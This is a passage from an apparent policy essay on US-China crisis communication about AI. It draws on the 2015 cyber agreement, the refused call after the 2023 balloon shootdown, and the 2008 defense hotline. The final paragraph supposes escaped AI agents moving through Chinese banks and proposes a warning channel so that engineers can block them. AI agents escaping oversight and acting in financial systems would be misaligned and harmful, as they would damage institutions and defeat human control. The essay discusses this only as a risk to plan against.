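In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The promise Obama and Xi made may explain part of the decline, but the decline had begun about a year before the promise, and China was reorganizing its military hackers at the time. The improvement did not last. In November 2018, when the two countries were in a trade war, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement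 allowed.

At best, the cyber agreement shows that China may keep an unverified promise for a while if breaking it is likely to bring punishment. It also shows that outsiders can monitor some promises without inspectors, because hacked companies can often find evidence of the break-in. A secret training run has no victim to report it, so the agreement is a better precedent for a promise not to steal AI models than for a limit on building them.

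The AI channel could go unanswered in a crisis, as a request for a military call did in February 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, and its defense ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. China had already suspended several military contacts in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Presidents Biden and Xi did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until they met at Woodside in November 2023.

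The two defense ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a direct telephone line, but they disagreed about when to use it. American officials wanted to talk because relations were bad, while Beijing treated talking as something the United States had to earn. If China treated communication about AI the same way, it might stop answering after a new chip restriction or an arms sale to Taiwan, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

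An AI emergency would give Beijing a stronger reason to answer a call from Washington than the balloon did. The balloon had already been shot down when Austin called, so China lost little by refusing. If escaped AI agents were moving through Chinese banks, refusing would mean missing information China could use to stop them. The two governments could also agree to send written warnings within a fixed number of hours, with the technical details attached, to an office that is always open. Chinese engineers could then start blocking the agents even if their leaders were too angry to speak to Washington.
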